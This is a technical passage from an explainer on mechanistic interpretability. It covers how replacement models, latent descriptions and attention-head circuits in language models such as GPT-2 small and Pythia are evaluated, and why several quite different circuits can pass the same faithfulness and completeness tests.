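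An explanation with fewer steps is easier to follow, but the original model may use more steps. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, which the CLT graph left out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT misrepresents its mechanism. The shorter explanation would then get the better replacement score despite being less accurate.

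Taking absolute values can also overstate how much a graph explains. Suppose two latents contribute +5 and −4 to a node and an error contributes +1. The node's net input is 2, and the error supplies half of it. In absolute values, the contributions total 10, and the error makes up only one tenth.

Pruning lowers the scores further, because influence from deleted nodes counts as error. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 27 nodes had a completeness score of 0.58. Raising the score to 0.70 took 55 nodes, and raising it to 0.87 took 236.

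All of these scores describe the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues also compared its behavior with the original's after small changes. In 20 prompts, they ablated each latent in the original model and measured the effect on later ones. The effect sizes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in the graph. They also perturbed both models in the same way. One layer later, the effects on the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalized squared error between them was about 0.4, and the gap grew over the following layers.

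Part of the agreement in such experiments is automatic. With attention frozen, suppressing one latent almost has to change the next one as the graph predicts, because the researchers calculated the edge between them from the same weights. Effects two or more steps away and changes in the model's answer are better evidence for the graph.

### Attention and later versions

Even a graph with a perfect replacement score would not explain why attention heads attend where they do. When a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. This edge is correct but explains little, because the graph does not show how induction heads find the word that followed "Aunt" last time. Similarly, when the model had to choose the year World War II ended from three options, the graph traced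 its answer "B" to a latent active just after that option's label, but did not show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year.

Error nodes caused a different failure when a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between latents and adds them to the graphs. The research group OpenMOSS has gone further with "complete replacement models", which use sparse substitutes for attention as well as for MLP blocks. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and graphs, now generates these graphs for the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B.

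Better training tools have also made CLTs available outside large companies. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released open code and trained CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, both higher than in Ameisen and colleagues' example, although the models and prompts differ. The CLTs explained only 70% to 80% of the variance, even though error nodes supplied only about 5% of the weighted influence. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention. They also tried training a CLT to maximize the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they continue to use reconstruction error as a proxy.

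### Scoring written descriptions

Graph scores count a latent as explained even if nobody knows what it responds to. Ameisen and colleagues found how easy it is to misjudge what a latent responds to when they studied two-digit addition, where they could check every possible input. From text samples alone, they had thought one latent responded to any sum ending in 5, but it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

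Bills and colleagues automated the writing and checking of such descriptions in 2023. A language model is given passages in which a neuron is active and writes a short description. A second model, the simulator, is given only the description and some new text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues adapted the approach to SAE latents and added tests that need less compute. In one test, called detection, a language model is given the description and predicts whether the latent is active in a given passage.

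Both kinds of score can be high despite serious errors. Correlation doesn't change if every prediction is a hundred times too large, or if a constant is added to all of them. Detection usually uses a balanced sample, such as 100 passages where the latent is active and 100 where it isn't. In ordinary text, a latent is inactive almost all the time, so a false alarm rate that looks small in a balanced sample can produce far more false activations than real ones.

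### Rewriting one layer in English

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested descriptions by making a language model run on them. They trained a transcoder on the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time, and a linear connection from input to output that bypassed the latents. An automated pipeline wrote a one-sentence description of each latent.

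Paulo and Belrose then replaced the transcoder's encoder, which computes how active each latent should be, with predictions from Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each latent, Llama read the description and a passage of text, and rated how strongly the last token matched the description. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave to each, and rescaled the result. They kept the 32 largest predictions, passed them through the transcoder's decoder and ran the rest of Pythia from there. Testing all the latents on 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions.

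Even with its own encoder, the transcoder raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. With every latent simulated from its description, the loss matched a checkpoint trained on 10% to 15% of the data, which is about as bad as setting the MLP block's output to zero. The result was similar for an SAE on the residual stream.

Zeroing is a much harder baseline to beat here than it was for SAEs on the residual stream, because it removes only one MLP block and leaves the rest of the model in place. The descriptions roughly matched it, with a loss recovered close to zero, which means they gave the later layers about as much misinformation as useful information.

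Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the latents and kept the real activity of the rest. Whatever fraction they replaced, replacing the latents that had the best detection scores was only slightly better than setting them to zero, and replacing a random selection was worse.

### Why nearly right descriptions fail

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to low specificity, the share of inactive latents that the simulator correctly predicts to be inactive. At any token, 32 latents are active and 32,736 are not. A simulator with 99% specificity would wrongly activate about 320 latents, ten times the number that should be active. The measured specificity was around 80%, which implies about 6,500 false activations. The simulator would need 99.9% specificity to reduce false activations to 32.

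Keeping only the 32 largest predictions limits how many latents reach the decoder, but most of the latents kept can still be wrong when there are thousands of false candidates and only 32 real ones. A description such as "words about sport" may be true of every passage that activates a latent and also fit hundreds of other latents. It would help a person understand what the latent is for but would not let anyone reproduce its activity.

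The rescaling step partly corrects for this. Paulo and Belrose adjusted each latent's predictions so that zeros, small values and large values occurred as often as they did in its real activity. Suppose a latent is active in 10 of 10,000 passages, but the simulator predicts activity in 2,000. The adjustment sets all but the 10 highest predictions to zero. If 4 of those 10 are right, specificity rises to 99.94%, but the simulator now misses 6 of the 10 real activations. Without the adjustment, the loss was close to that of a model that had barely begun training.

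The rewritten model performed better than the one with the MLP output at zero when Paulo and Belrose calibrated the predictions to match the distribution of real activity on the test passages, rather than on a separate sample of 10 million tokens. They expect that a larger sample of predictions would give a similar gain without using the test passages, but it was too expensive to try. Both calibrations use information from the transcoder about how often and how strongly each latent fires, which the written descriptions don't contain.

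### Better explainers and richer descriptions

A stronger or better trained explainer might write more precise descriptions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned language models to describe SAE latents from Llama-3.1-8B. On latents outside the training set, activity simulated from the new descriptions had an average correlation of about 0.45 with the real activity, compared with 0.43 for the existing descriptions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama scored no higher than the 8-billion-parameter model explaining itself.

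The gain is small. For a single latent, a correlation of 0.45 would mean that even the best linear rescaling of the predictions accounts for only about 20% of the variance in its activity.

Paulo and Belrose suggest asking the explainer to contrast each latent with very similar ones, so that the descriptions include what sets them apart. Another approach drops fixed descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation vector in English and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to include information that helps rebuild the vector.

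The descriptions can contain information that doesn't readily appear in the original model's answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how accurately the language model Qwen3-8B could identify hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone writing in English. The model was given either the text itself or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations while reading the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question.

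Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a specific description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training compares each reconstruction with a single target and doesn't require the description to rule out other accounts of the activity. A vague description will usually make the reconstruction somewhat less accurate, but training doesn't directly test whether the description would fit a similar activation equally well.

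A description can also help with reconstruction without describing the computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that both language models begin by training on summaries of the preceding text. The second model is itself a language model, so it can use a good summary of a passage to recompute some of what the original model computed from the passage. The first model sees the activation it has to describe, whereas the simulator in Paulo and Belrose's experiment had to predict the activity from the text and one fixed sentence per latent.

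## Isolating a circuit and testing it alone

Replacing part of a model with a sparse network introduces errors. Circuit research avoids them by keeping the model's own parts. Researchers pick a behavior, look for the attention heads and connections that produce it, ablate the rest, and measure how much of the behavior remains.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard example is the circuit that GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

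The model's score was its logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the number a model assigns to a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John".

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. They replaced one head's direct contribution to a later part of the model with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names, and checked how far the logit difference fell. This led them first to the heads that write the answer, then to the heads that steer those, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

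| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction | Send a similar signal using the record left by the previous token heads |
| Inhibition | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
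| Negative name mover | Lower the probability of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, they were surprised to find that the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(X) be the average logit difference when the heads in X run normally and every other head is fixed at its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. M is the full model and C is the circuit. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by the gap

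|F(M) − F(C)|

which was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56. The circuit therefore kept 87% of the model's performance.

This test ablated only attention heads and left all the MLP blocks running. Ablating any one MLP block except the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore achieved the 87% with the help of MLP blocks that the explanation doesn't cover.

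A faithful circuit can also omit parts that matter. If a model has two identical circuits and needs only one, either will be perfectly faithful alone. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by removing the same set of parts, K, from both the circuit and the model. A complete circuit keeps

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

small for every K within the circuit, where "\" means "without". Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could try only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. These worst-case sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation.

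Minimality asks whether each head v makes a difference, at least after the removal of some other set K:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

Every head passed, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the full logit difference.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it matched the model's average score better than the 26 heads did. But random removals easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, so using faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the worse explanation.

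A circuit can pass the minimality test without being the smallest possible. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and parts whose outputs combine by exclusive or, so that two equal signals cancel. The network's output is always x₂. One part outputs x₂ and two others each output x₁. A circuit of these three parts gives the right output, and removing any one of them breaks it, so all three pass the test. But the part that outputs x₂ would be enough on its own.

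### Automated discovery

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, and models have many possible connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count 80,581 edges between the components of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

Most automated methods build on activation patching, a form of resample ablation. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, then insert an activation from either run into the other and measure the change in output. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works backward through the edges, patching each one separately and deleting it if the output changes by less than a set threshold.

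Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation:

effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

A single backward pass gives the gradients used to estimate every edge's effect. The estimate is poor when the network's response is far from linear, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest estimated effects.

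Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare such methods on four tasks, including indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Any single circuit's score depends on how many edges the researcher keeps, so the benchmark scores each method over a range of circuit sizes. If C_k is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a fraction k of the edges, the two measures are

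CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best. Leaving out the negative name mover heads can push the circuit's logit difference above the model's, which raises CPR but counts as an error in CMD.

EAP-IG had the best average score on both measures. For indirect object identification, the best CMD scores were between 0.01 and 0.03 across four models. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the best score for Llama-3.1 8B was 0.18. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

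These areas are a poor measure of how well small circuits work, because half of the range of k covers circuits with more than half the model's edges. Mueller and colleagues estimate the area from ten sizes, the largest being 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, and join the points with straight lines. A method whose circuits recover nothing at 10% of the edges or below, and everything at 20% or above, would have a CMD of about 0.15. That is better than the best result on the harder science questions, even though none of the method's small circuits would work.

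The methods can rank differently when circuits are small. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested Pythia models on a copying task in which a sequence such as A B C D appears once and the model must supply D after a later A B C. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits had about 3% to 12% of the edges and recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy. EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2% to 15%. EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so its top-ranked edges may not form a working path. The two studies also used different tasks, and accuracy can fall to zero while some of the logit difference remains.

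### AND gates and OR gates

Patching one part at a time can miss parts that work together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this with logic gates. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two signals worth 1 each. The first signal requires both parts A1 and A2 (an AND gate), while the second requires at least one of parts A3 and A4 (an OR gate).

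In the clean run, corrupting either A3 or A4 alone changes nothing because the other still works. Attribution patching therefore gives both a low score and misses the OR gate. ACDC deletes A3, but deleting A4 as well would then change the output, so it keeps only one of the two. Restoring parts of the corrupted run has the opposite problem. Restoring A3 alone brings back the second signal, but restoring only A1 or only A2 does not bring back the first.

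Many later studies also use a simpler completeness test than Wang and colleagues did. They ablate the circuit and measure what the rest of the model can still do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for instance, compute

(m(M \ C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

which should be zero for a complete circuit. In the example with four parts, the two scores are:

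| Circuit | Faithfulness (ideal: 100%) | Performance left without it (ideal: 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A4 | 100% | 50% |
| A1, A3, A4 | 50% | 0% |
| All four | 100% | 0% |

The first circuit looks perfect if researchers report only faithfulness. The second gets a perfect completeness score although it lacks A2. Chen and colleagues recommend searching in both directions. Parts found only when the search starts from the clean run belong to AND gates, and parts found only when it starts from the corrupted run belong to OR gates. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, much like the name movers and their backups, while AND gates often joined different functions needed for the task.

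### How the test changes the score

A fixed circuit's faithfulness still depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the indirect object circuit with different procedures.

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular word positions, but had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose to a median well over 100%. The score fell when they used activations from a single corrupted sentence instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every position in the sentence. Some of these results would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit, and might have led them to include different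 edges.

The score also depended on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 0.3. The ratio of the averages is 56%, but the average of the two ratios is 175%. On the real circuit, averaging the ratios also gave a substantially higher score. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit's average performance is close to the model's partly because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

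Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the task's definition. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include the components that determine that a name comes next. Mean ablation preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Both tests are legitimate, but their percentages measure different things.

The score can also depend on which connections the test leaves in place. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level tests, which preserve only the selected edges, from source-level tests, which preserve every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. They ran ACDC separately on rare and common tokens and tested the edges it selected in every case. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, this shared core scored about 12% in the edge-level test and 97% in the source-level test. In the smallest model, the two scores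 differed by 22 percentage points.

These figures apply to the shared core. The full circuits for the larger models did well even in the edge-level test. The core of Pythia-1.4b was clearly inadequate alone, but it looked nearly perfect in the source-level test because that test included edges that ACDC had not selected. Edge-level scores can also be higher, as Miller and colleagues found for the indirect object circuit. They recommend testing a circuit in the form in which researchers state it, so a claim about edges needs an edge-level test.

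### A template or an ability

A faithfulness score applies only to prompts like those in the test set, which may be much narrower than the task's name suggests. The indirect object circuit explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences from 15 templates. Wang and colleagues also tested prompts with an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They had expected more errors because the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so the result supports their explanation. But the inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis of the original templates did not cover.

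Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how far circuits carry over to variants of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the subject matter. They then found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG and tested it on the others. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

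| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first box in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth box. The 86 one-way cases show that a circuit with a high score on one version of a task may not explain another version. The model may not have 86 pairs of separate mechanisms, though, since transfer in one direction could mean that one variant uses everything the other does and more.

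A circuit that scores well on a broader test set may still combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting circuit, with 5% of the model's edges, had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found on either task alone scored close to zero or below on the other. Almost all the edges in the mixed circuit were also in one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had merged two mechanisms, which the high faithfulness scores did not reveal.

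Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter for each prompt before searching for circuits. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, this grouping largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the circuits found from these groups were not consistently more distinct than those from a random split. The reverse problem, where several circuits explain the same prompts equally well, needs other tests.

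### Circuit size at a fixed level of performance

Researchers can also fix the required performance and look for the smallest circuit that achieves it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) to compare ordinary models with models they had trained to have few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

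Researchers trained sparse and dense models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss with every other node fixed at its average activation. Each node was a single neuron or channel, a much smaller unit than an attention head. The sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same overall loss on code. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

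The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them, so the parts may also do other things.

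Another circuit chooses between one and two closing brackets for a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a high score on the original ones.

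Gao, Rajaram and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits seemed simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so they don't expect to train frontier models this way. Their attempts to link sparse models to existing dense ones are preliminary. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of dense models.

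Dense models may also have smaller circuits than earlier work suggested. Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, making neurons about as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Many earlier researchers had used SAEs because they assumed neurons would give much larger circuits.

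Much of the improvement came from counting a different unit. Earlier comparisons counted entries of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues counted the neurons inside the block, before it combines them into that vector, and this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Circuit sizes are therefore comparable only when the units and the search method are the same. The test ablated only MLP neurons, so the 200 neurons produce the right verb with all the model's attention heads intact.

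## Different circuits that pass the same tests

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can reproduce the model's behavior on the test prompts. Other circuits may score just as well, and if they are very different, finding one of them isn't enough to determine how the model performs the task.

### Two nodes that copy the input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and an OR gate combines them, so the output always equals X. A candidate circuit keeps some of the nodes and holds the others at 0. The table compares the network with what each circuit predicts, both in a normal run and when a researcher forces one node to 1:

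| | Normal run | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | X | 1 | X |
| B alone | X | X | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a normal run, three of the four circuits are perfectly faithful. Minimality rules out the one with both nodes, even though it is the only circuit that matches the network in every column. A alone and B alone remain tied, because swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged. Forcing single nodes to 1 identifies the circuit with both nodes and shows that both feed the output.

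*Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each sufficient for the same result. It recommends that researchers who have only the faithfulness scores report all the circuits that fit, rather than picking one.

Suppose we turn B into a backup by changing the network so that B copies X only when A is 0. In a normal run, A alone now determines the output and B stays at 0, but every entry in the table remains the same. A researcher would have to record B's activity during a normal run to notice the difference. Real models contain parts that behave somewhat like this, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation after ablating attention heads or whole layers in other language models, and called it the hydra effect.

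Researchers can check every possible explanation of a very small network. Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 for networks trained on Boolean functions such as AND and OR. They tried finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and they also tried proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, many networks had several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations for each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's internal activity. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size.

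### Searching for circuits that share few edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used a search method called DiscoGP, which learns whether to keep each of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. It rewards circuits that give the right answers when every other edge carries zero, use few edges, and leave the model unable to do the task once removed. After finding one circuit, R, the researchers ran the search again with an added penalty:

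overlap penalty = (1 ÷ |E|) × Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the total number of edges, l_e is the number the search learns for edge e, and σ(l_e) is roughly the probability of keeping that edge. The search can still reuse an edge from R, but only if the benefit outweighs the penalty.

For indirect object identification, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, or 3.6% and 4.0% of the total. Both scored the correct name above the incorrect one in every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. On other tasks, including grammatical agreement and Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and each circuit was at least 91% accurate.

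The two circuits' components overlapped by 64%. But each circuit included around 70% of all components, and random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. The circuits therefore differ mainly in how they connect the components.

When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed either circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The remaining edges included more than 90% of the other circuit, which had scored 100% alone. These circuits therefore differ from nodes A and B in the OR gate, where removing one node leaves the other working.

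### The edges that every circuit shared

In a longer run, Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the penalized search 20 times and got circuits that averaged about 930 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers concluded that the searches were not converging on a common core.

Counting shared edges understates how much the circuits have in common. Only 11 edges appear in all 20 circuits, but that is a very strict requirement, and random sets of this size would almost certainly share no edges. More importantly, those 11 edges were over 90% accurate by themselves, so all the circuits contained the same small subgraph that could do most of the task.

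The researchers found that three of those 11 edges form a chain that was 86.7% accurate on its own. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to an attention head in a late layer, then to the output. Removing all three edges from the full model reduced its accuracy from 100% to 31%. All 20 circuits contain this chain, which could explain why the rest of the model fails when any one of them is removed.

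Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even these edges are not essential. When they removed any one of them from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. When they excluded all three from the search, it found no accurate circuit for the whole task, but it did find accurate circuits once they split the sentences by the order of the names, so that "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" became separate tasks.

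The three edges form a single chain, so removing one is enough to break it. Doing so barely changed the full model's accuracy, so the model doesn't depend on the chain as a whole. Removing any two of the edges reduced accuracy to about 31%, and this drop must come from breaking other paths that use the same edges.

The chain probably solves the task differently from the full model. It carries information about what the attention head copies but not about where the head attends, so the head should attend equally to every word. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the probability of the names it attends to. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", equal attention would lower the probability of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and so lowers the probability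 of the right answer. If so, the three edges can do the task alone, but their accuracy is little evidence of how GPT-2 normally does it.

### The argument from superposition

Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue mathematically that low-overlap circuits should be common. Because the residual stream is a sum, different combinations of components can contribute nearly the same total. The proof assumes that each edge e adds a fixed vector s_e to the model's outputs on the test prompts, so the effect of a circuit C is

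S(C) = Σ s_e, summed over the edges e in C

Suppose no entry of any s_e is larger than B. For circuits with s edges, every entry of S(C) lies between −sB and sB. Now divide this range into boxes of width δ. If the outputs have D dimensions, the number of boxes is at most

(⌈2sB ÷ δ⌉ + 1)^D

If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two must share a box, so their outputs differ by at most δ. With enough circuits in one box, two of them must also have few edges in common. When δ is small compared with the gap between the model's top two choices, both circuits should give the same answers.

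The argument makes such circuits plausible but doesn't show that they exist in GPT-2. Two circuits that share a box agree with each other, but the theorem has to assume separately that they agree with the full model. There are also too few circuits for the argument to cover realistic tests. The proof uses one edge for each attention head and MLP block, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which gives at most 2^156 circuits. Any useful δ needs at least three boxes per dimension, so once there are 99 prompts with one output each, the formula gives more boxes than circuits, and two circuits are no longer guaranteed to share a box.

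### Repeating an ordinary search

The penalized search was designed to find different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead repeated an ordinary search, ACDC, and tested whether the differences between the resulting circuits mattered. They used their sequence-copying task and drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. With three samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, ACDC produced 75 circuits.

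The circuits looked specialized for token frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare tokens had more edges, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands (38.5% versus 36.6% in Pythia-1.4b).

To test this impression, the researchers started with only the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions, then added the edges unique to one band. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others. The supposedly specialized edges therefore helped with rare and common tokens almost equally. Only about 1% of them appeared in all three samples from their own band.

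The edges selected in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Individual circuits may lack some of these edges, since each edge had to appear in only three conditions. The edge-level test showed that the edges common to all five conditions are too few to work alone in Pythia-1.4b. The circuits seem to be variations on one route, completed by different edges.

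In another test, which didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers took the model's internal state at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into a run on a prompt from a different band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The models therefore represent the answer in a similar way for rare and common tokens.

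Finding no functional difference would mean little if the tests could not detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules, with the first token indicating which to use. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other recalling a memorized pair. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

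### Changing the prompts or the settings

Some of the variation between circuits is estimation noise, which a better search can reduce. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied circuits found from different samples of the same kind of prompt. EAP-IG weights all the gradients in its average equally, whereas their method gives more weight to those where the activation changes more. Its circuits were at least as consistent across samples as EAP-IG's, and often more consistent.

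Changing the wording had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can express a task in countless ways. Low overlap is weak evidence for this, as the Pythia circuits show. Wu and colleagues also give one example of a functional difference, in which a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence promoted singular verbs in another.

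In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) kept the model and task fixed and varied the analyst's choices. Mahale combined six search objectives with different ablations, metrics, size thresholds, prompts and random seeds, all taken from published work. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, 15,840 combinations yielded 7,561 circuits, and the median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

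A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, about which layers mattered most and how concentrated the circuit was. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement was that early layers mattered most, and the next most common was that late layers did.

Mahale also compared which sentences the circuits got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.015. Mahale therefore concludes that the searches were not sampling interchangeable circuits.

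But many of the circuits could not do the task. About a third had only 10 edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was around 51%. Two circuits that perform at chance will agree about half the time, whatever mechanisms they contain. Over half of the circuits had passed a threshold based on comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance the model loses when the circuit is removed. A circuit can score well on that measure without being able to do the task on its own.

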